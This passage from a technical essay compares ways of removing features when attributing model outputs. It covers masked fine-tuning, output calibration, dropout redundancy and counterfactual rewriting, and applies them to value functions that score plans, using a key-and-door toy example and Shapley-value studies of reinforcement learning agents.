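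They then masked the highest-ranked words step by step, recomputing the ranking each time, and compared the fall in performance with that from masking random words. On a sentiment dataset, the average gap was 12.2 points for gradients and 51.6 for leave-one-out, which ranks each word by the effect of masking it alone. A search for the most damaging order of masking reached 56.4. Leave-one-out and the search both mask words, as the test does, and the search also optimises the test score directly, which partly explains their lead. Madsen and colleagues attribute some of the lead to masked fine-tuning, which they say made these methods more faithful. They acknowledge that they did not compare the results with those from an ordinary model, because they consider the test invalid there.

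The fine-tuned model counts as the original only if it is the one people use. Madsen and colleagues want to measure the same model that is deployed, so the masking has to happen before deployment. If a model is already in use, a fine-tuned copy is a substitute for it. Similar accuracy doesn't show that the copy relies on the same features, as Frye and colleagues' two census networks illustrate.

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) compares explanation methods using a single copy of the classifier, fine-tuned on inputs with up to a fixed share β of features randomly removed. The test never removes more than this share of an input's features. If β is 10% and an explanation highlights 300 of 1,000 features, the test removes at most 100 of the 300, chosen at random, and averages the loss of accuracy over many such choices.

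Zheng and colleagues check F-Fidelity by corrupting an explanation method's output with increasing amounts of random noise, so that the right ranking of the versions is known. They report that F-Fidelity recovers this ranking better than earlier tests on images, text and time series. The ranking is only right if the uncorrupted method was good, since noise can't make a useless explanation worse. The cap also controls how many features the test removes, but not where they are. A hundred patches drawn from one object are more clustered than a hundred drawn from the whole image, and Song and colleagues found that clustering alone can do great damage.

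### Correcting the outputs of a frozen model

Sridhar and colleagues, whose brain-scan classifier changed its answer to "healthy" when irrelevant regions were blacked out, leave the model untouched. Their method, MCal, takes the vector z of raw class scores on an ablated input and replaces it with

Wz + b

They fit the matrix W and the vector b on pairs of intact and ablated inputs, so that the corrected prediction on the ablated input matches the class the model predicted for the intact one. For the brain scans, which have four classes, they fit 20 numbers. The problem is convex, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local solution, and fitting took five seconds or less in their timing runs. Because the bias varies with the share of features removed, they recommend a separate correction for each share.

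The tests of MCal covered eight medical datasets and used an image transformer, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and boosted decision trees. Bias is measured here as the KL divergence between the class frequencies a model predicts on ablated inputs and on intact ones. MCal lowered it from 0.170 to 0.0088 on one imaging dataset and from 0.102 to about 0.00002 on one tabular dataset. MCal often did better than fine-tuning on masked inputs, though fine-tuning did better on the brain scans. In this comparison, MCal used a specialised correction for each removal rate, while fine-tuning used one model for all of them. With a single correction, MCal usually did worse.

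Sridhar and colleagues conclude that the bias is often a superficial artifact of the output. Their measure can't establish that, because it only compares class totals. A classifier that assigned classes to ablated scans at random, in the right proportions, would have zero bias. They do report that accuracy improved at every ablation rate, which is better evidence that the correction recovers something real. LIME and SHAP explanations of the brain-scan model also scored better on a test of whether the top features preserve the model's confidence. But MCal trains the outputs to preserve the original prediction on ablated inputs, so some gain on that test is expected.

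In the toy, a straight line can correct the scores from ablating either the key or the door, but no single line corrects both exactly. Setting the key to zero produces a score of −50 for plans with an open door and 0 for the rest. A line that takes −50 to 10 and 0 to 0.36 turns these into exactly the conditional averages. Setting the door to zero produces 2 for plans with a key and 0 for those without. The right values there are 8.55 and 0, which need a different line. Both ablations remove one concept out of two, so a correction chosen by the share of concepts removed has to use the same line for both. The best such line, under squared error, turns −50, 0 and 2 into 9.7, 3.3 and 3.1.

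Some damage cannot be corrected. If the scorer gave (0, 1) a score of 0 instead of −50, setting the key to zero would make every plan score 0. The corrected score could then only be the overall average, 4.7, even though the scorer still received the state of the door. A surrogate avoids this loss because it uses the kept features directly.

### Does training with gaps spread the computation out?

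Dropout applies the same idea inside the network by switching components off at random during training. The objection is that such training encourages redundancy, which makes a computation harder to locate.

Suppose two components both carry the value s, and the output w₁s + w₂s should equal s. Without dropout, any weights that add up to 1 are perfect, including 1 and 0. Now let dropout switch each component off 10% of the time and scale it up by 1/0.9 otherwise, which keeps its average unchanged. In units of s², the expected squared error is

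(1 − w₁ − w₂)² + (w₁² + w₂²)/9

Relying on one component gives an error of at least 0.100. Splitting the work equally between the two, with a weight of about 0.47 on each, lowers the error to 0.053. Ablating one component of the trained network then removes half the output, whereas in a network that relied on a single component it would remove all of the output or none. In a deeper network, one component could compensate fully for the loss of the other, as the backup heads in GPT-2-small nearly do, and ablating either would have almost no effect.

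Fine-tuning on masked inputs could do the same to words or pixels. It also violates Li and Janson's condition that an ablation change nothing in the model except the component's value. Surrogates and output corrections avoid this problem because neither alters the original network.

Hase and colleagues' results are consistent with the argument. Removing the most important words lowered the model's confidence less after counterfactual training than after standard training on all six datasets. With their best search method, the drop shrank from 72.8 to 47.8 points on BoolQ and from 37.7 to 24.1 on FEVER. The smaller drops could mean that the model had learned to rely on more words, or that unfamiliar gaps had exaggerated the standard model's drops. Hase and colleagues favor the second explanation.

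*The Hydra Effect* found self-repair in language models trained without dropout, so avoiding dropout doesn't guarantee that a computation stays in one place. That leaves open how much dropout adds to self-repair. One could measure this by training the same network with and without dropout, ablating components singly and in groups, and checking whether the difference between the joint damage and the sum of the separate damages is larger with dropout.

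## How do these remedies apply when the thing scored is a plan?

Some agents decide what to do by imagining plans and scoring them. A world model, a learned model of how the agent's surroundings behave, represents each plan as a combination of concepts, such as a key and an open door. A learned value function then scores the whole combination, and the agent follows the plan with the highest score.

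In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety Series Just Finished*, Steven Byrnes expects an artificial general intelligence built on the brain's principles to have much in common with this design. He compares its safety-relevant parts to actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, predicts with a world model, and has an actor that chooses actions and a critic that evaluates them. Unlike the toy scorer, which produces one score, his critic produces several at once.

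To learn what such an agent values, a researcher can ask which concept produced a plan's score. The natural test is to remove a concept and score the plan again, but removal can mean several things because some concepts in a plan, unlike the pixels of a photograph, stand for events that cause others. If the world model predicts an open door because the agent has a key, the result depends on whether the researcher removes the key before or after that prediction.

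### Three ways to remove the key

A researcher can do any of the following to the plan (1, 1), which has a key and an open door and scores 10:

- **Hide the key.** Set the key to zero after the world model has finished, and leave the door open.
- **Leave the key unspecified.** Fill it in with whatever fits an open door.
- **Take the key away.** Suppose that the agent has no key, and let the world model work out what happens next. The door stays shut.

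The table compares the toy scorer with a second scorer that does not use the key and gives 10 to any open door and 0 to any shut door.

| Removal | Plan scored | Drop, toy scorer | Drop, door-only scorer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hide the key | (0, 1) | 60 | 0 |
| Leave it unspecified | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Take it away | (0, 0) | 10 | 10 |

As before, the drop of 60 is an artifact, and the drop of 0 occurs because the open door already implies the key. The drop of 10 is the loss the agent would expect if it had no key.

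Taking the key away therefore seems closest to what people mean when they ask how much a key matters to a plan. But it also counts everything the key brings about, so the door-only scorer loses 10 points too, although it never reads the entry for the key.

We can divide the toy scorer's 10 points without using the untrained plan, (0, 1). Shutting the door while keeping the key turns (1, 1) into (1, 0) and lowers the score by 8. Removing the key as well gives (0, 0) and lowers it by another 2. The door-only scorer loses 10 at the first step and nothing at the second, so this comparison distinguishes the two scorers. If the key is removed first, the plan passes through (0, 1), and the toy scorer loses 60 and then gains 50.

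Even the 2 points don't show that the agent wants a key for its own sake. A value function learns to predict future reward, so it may score a key behind a shut door higher than no key because the agent might still open the door later.

### Why taking the key away needs a causal model

The training proportions alone don't determine what happens to the door when the key is taken away. Suppose the key hangs on a hook inside the room, and the agent gets it by going through an open door. The 10% of plans with a key and a shut door are the ones where the agent already had a spare. The proportions are the same as before, but taking the key off the hook leaves the door open, so the result is (0, 1) and the drop is 60.

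Looking up training plans without a key would not show whether keys open doors, because the door is shut in all of those plans either way. A world model that has learned only which concepts occur together would make the same mistake. The model must also represent whether keys open doors.

In the version with the hook, (0, 1) is also a plan that could occur. The score of −50 is still arbitrary, but the agent would act on it and avoid an open door whenever the hook was empty. A researcher would want to know that, so removing an off-distribution score from the analysis isn't always right.

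How the key goes missing also matters, because the agent saves the time spent fetching it if it never gets the key, but not if it drops the key at the door. A real plan has many such steps, and the researcher has to decide which of them to keep fixed and whether the agent may switch to another plan, such as climbing through a window.

### What each remedy would need

Generative in-filling needs a generator of coherent plans, and the agent's own world model is an obvious candidate. It produces plans in the form that the value function normally receives, which an outside generator might not. But its errors, like those of any generator, would affect the attribution.

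The world model may also favour some plans over others. A planning agent has a reason to look for completions that score well, so samples from its planning process will be biased towards them. Suppose we remove the door from (1, 1). If we draw completions in the training proportions, the average score is 8.55, a drop of 1.45. If the agent instead draws two completions and passes on the better one, the door is left shut only when it is shut in both draws, which happens about 3.3% of the time. The drop shrinks to 0.26, so the door looks less important because the in-filler tends to put it back. The researcher could avoid this only by sampling from the world model before any selection by score. How large the bias would be in a trained agent is unknown.

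Optimal ablation chooses a constant using a set of plans, and that set must be stated. Over all the toy's training plans, the best constant for the key is about 0.999. An agent that always picks the best-scoring plan carries out only (1, 1). If the set contains only the plans it carries out, a constant of 1 reproduces every score exactly, and the key appears to contribute nothing. The set should therefore include plans that the agent considered and rejected.

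For a planning agent, it also matters whether an ablation changes which plan scores highest. With the key fixed at the optimal constant, 0.999, (1, 1) remains the agent's best choice and scores far above the other two training plans, but it comes last when the key is set to its mean or to zero. Using the mean or zero would therefore make it appear that the agent can't choose well without information about the key. None of these constants removes the key in the causal sense, because the world model doesn't revise the rest of the plan.

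Retraining a value function without the key gives a different value function, and the difference can be larger in reinforcement learning than in image classification because the agent's behaviour affects which situations it meets. A new agent may gather different data as well as fit it differently. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* raises two further problems with retraining a policy, the rule by which an agent picks actions. Training may fail to converge when the agent can't observe everything it needs. If the original policy was suboptimal, or didn't come from rewards at all, a policy trained to maximise reward with fewer features may bear little relation to it.

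A surrogate trained on the existing value function's scores avoids most of this, but it needs a representative sample of plans and, like in-filling, leaves out the key's causal effects.

### Hiding features from a value function

A brief search found no study that removes concepts from a plan, scores the result with a learned value function or reward model, and controls for off-distribution states. The closest work removes features of an agent's current state, such as its coordinates on a grid.

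Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, point out that earlier researchers applied the SHAP software to agents as if state features were independent. Beechey et al. instead fill in the unknown features from the agent's own experience, by averaging the value function over states that agree with the known features, weighted by how often the agent visits each one.

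One of their examples is a small grid in which the agent always moves north. The agent loses 1 point per move and gains 10 for reaching the goal, so the return (the total reward still to come) is 8 from the lower row and 9 from the upper one. If neither coordinate is known, the average prediction is 8.5. Learning that the agent is in the lower row reduces the prediction to 8, whether or not the horizontal position is known, so the vertical coordinate gets a Shapley value of −0.5. Yet the agent would still go north and earn 8 points if it knew neither coordinate.

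Noughts and crosses gives the opposite result. Against a perfect opponent, an optimal agent always draws, so its value function predicts 0 for every position it meets. Every square therefore gets a Shapley value of zero, including the two squares where the opponent's marks force the agent to block a line.

Beechey and colleagues conclude that such values explain the value function as a predictor but not how well the agent performs. To explain performance, they hide features from the agent in one state and measure its return. In that state, the agent chooses each action with its average probability over all states that match the features it can still see. It has full information in every other state. By this measure, the two opposing marks get the most credit, and neither coordinate in the small grid gets any.

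This method can also show that a piece of information is harmful. In a taxi game, seeing the destination before picking up the passenger lowered the agent's expected return. When the agent didn't know where the passenger was, knowing the destination made it more likely to drive there with an empty taxi.

Not knowing whether you have a key is different from having no key. An agent that can't see whether it has one may still walk up to the door and open it. The performance method measures how much the information helps the agent, without changing the situation itself.

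These results come from exact calculations in small worlds, the largest with about 175,000 states. They match intuition, but they don't test what happens when a learned generator supplies the missing features.

In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) replace the exact averages with a surrogate trained on masked states, and train a second network to output the Shapley values directly. They tested this on a version of Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, where they could compute the exact answers. For explanations of the agent's return, the mean squared error fell below 0.01. Errors in the surrogate carried over into the Shapley values.

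Training the surrogate on the largest version, which has 36 features and at least 280 billion states, took about 1.2 million updates, roughly as many as on versions with far fewer states. Beechey and Şimşek note that stable training doesn't show that the explanations are right, because the true values are unknown at that size.

They also trained an agent and the networks explaining its value function at the same time. With one or two explanation updates per agent update, the error rose sharply when the agent improved quickly, but with 10 or 50 it stayed fairly low. An explanation of a value function can therefore go out of date within a single training run.

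They also tried to explain an agent's behaviour using only data from earlier in its training. Reweighting the old data towards the current policy reduced the error, but fresh data still gave better results. They add that stored experience covers a large state space only sparsely. Coverage would be even sparser for plans, because the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of concepts.

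### Changing the game instead of the picture

In a video game, a researcher can change the game's state and let the game draw the new screen. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) used this method to test claims based on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect an agent. The paper found 46 such claims in 11 papers, and only three of the claims came with more direct experimental evidence.

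Saliency methods often blur or cover pixels, which can produce screens that the game would never draw. Atrey and colleagues changed the game's internal state instead, using versions of Atari games built for this purpose. They trained one type of agent on two games and tested three hypotheses:

| Game | Hypothesis | Change to the game | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breakout | The agent aims at a tunnel through the bricks | Shift the bricks sideways, with or without the ball and paddle | Saliency on the tunnel changed with its position |
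| Amidar | The agent uses the displayed score as a guide | Fix, reset, randomise or count down the score | Rewards changed but saliency on the score followed nearly the same course |
| Amidar | The agent watches for nearby enemies | Move enemies closer or further away | Saliency hardly depended on distance |

The test with the displayed score used 50 samples of each change. The four correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, and only one was statistically significant. The saliency map therefore gave little indication of how much a change would hurt the agent.

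The enemy test shows why intervening is worthwhile. Over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, one of the five enemies tended to become more salient as it came closer, with a correlation of −0.275 between distance and salience. When Atrey and colleagues moved that enemy themselves, the correlation was −0.028. Something else that varied with distance during play probably caused the original correlation.

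Changing the game state keeps the picture consistent with the game, but the situation may still be unfamiliar to the agent. Amidar is deterministic, so in normal play the score tracks the agent's progress. A score that starts at 3,000 and counts down breaks that link, much as (0, 1) breaks the link between key and door. The agent may have played worse because this combination of score and progress was new to it, and the experiment had no control for this. Similarly, the Breakout agent may have learned to aim at tunnels only where it usually makes them.

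Atrey and colleagues also warn about "fat-hand" interventions, which unintentionally change other relevant things along with the intended one. For example, moving the player also changes its distance from every enemy. When removing the key also shuts the door, the intervention changes both by design. This is a mistake only if the researcher then credits the key alone with the 10 points.

*IMPACT-VLA* (2026) scores parts of the input to a robot's control policy by whether the robot completes its task. It divides the input into blocks, each covering one type of input during one phase of the task, and replaces some of them. Every run begins from the same starting state and continues until the task ends. A block that changes the robot's next movement but not the outcome would therefore receive no credit.

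### Retraining an imitator

*Explaining Imitation Learning through Frames* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) adapts ROAR to agents that learn by copying demonstrations. Their method, R2RISE, removes random stretches of the demonstrations, trains a new agent on the rest and measures its return in the game. A stretch gets a high score if agents trained with it tend to do well.

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues used 20 recorded games of 1,000 frames each, divided into stretches of 10 frames. They planned to train 100 agents for each combination of five removal levels and five random seeds, or 2,500 agents for each learning method on each game. They acknowledge that this is impractical for an agent that takes days to train.

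In the shooting game BeamRider, agents trained on the highest-scoring stretches always did better than agents trained on the same amount of the lowest-scoring ones. In Breakout this held when agents received up to 60% of the data, but performance fluctuated above that. The random masks avoid ROAR's leakage problem, but each mask was used to train only one agent. Repeated games with that agent don't show how much another training run would have differed, so some of the variation between masks may be chance.

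Like ROAR, R2RISE measures what is useful for training, whereas an attribution for a plan should describe what an existing value function responds to.

### Rewriting the input of a reward model

Reward models are closer to the plan scorer because they give a single score to a complete answer. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) measures how much such a model responds to one attribute of a text, such as its sentiment. It uses a language model to rewrite the answer with the aim of changing only that attribute, but the language model often makes other changes too, such as correcting typos.

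Their solution is to rewrite the answer twice. Suppose positive sentiment is worth 3 points and correct spelling is worth 1. The original answer is positive but misspelled, so it scores 3. Rewriting it to be negative also corrects the spelling, so the rewrite scores 1 and sentiment appears to be worth 2. Rewriting that version to be positive again gives a score of 4. Both rewrites are spelled correctly, so the difference between their scores is 3, the true value of sentiment.

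Reber and colleagues prove that this works on average if the side effects of rewriting do not depend on the direction of the change and contribute additively to the reward, without interacting with the attribute.

Plans can violate both. If keys open doors, removing the key from (1, 1) also shuts the door, and restoring it opens the door in only 45 of 55 cases. The double rewrite gives 8.55 − 0 = 8.55 points. A key adds 2 points when the door stays shut, so the other 6.55 come from the door. The method cancels side effects that happen in both directions, such as corrected spelling, but it can't cancel a consequence of the attribute itself.

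*SAFER* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to find safety-related features inside a reward model, then tests them by corrupting or cleaning the preference data. This is evidence that the features matter for safety judgements, but changing training data is a different test from removing a concept from the input of a trained reward model.
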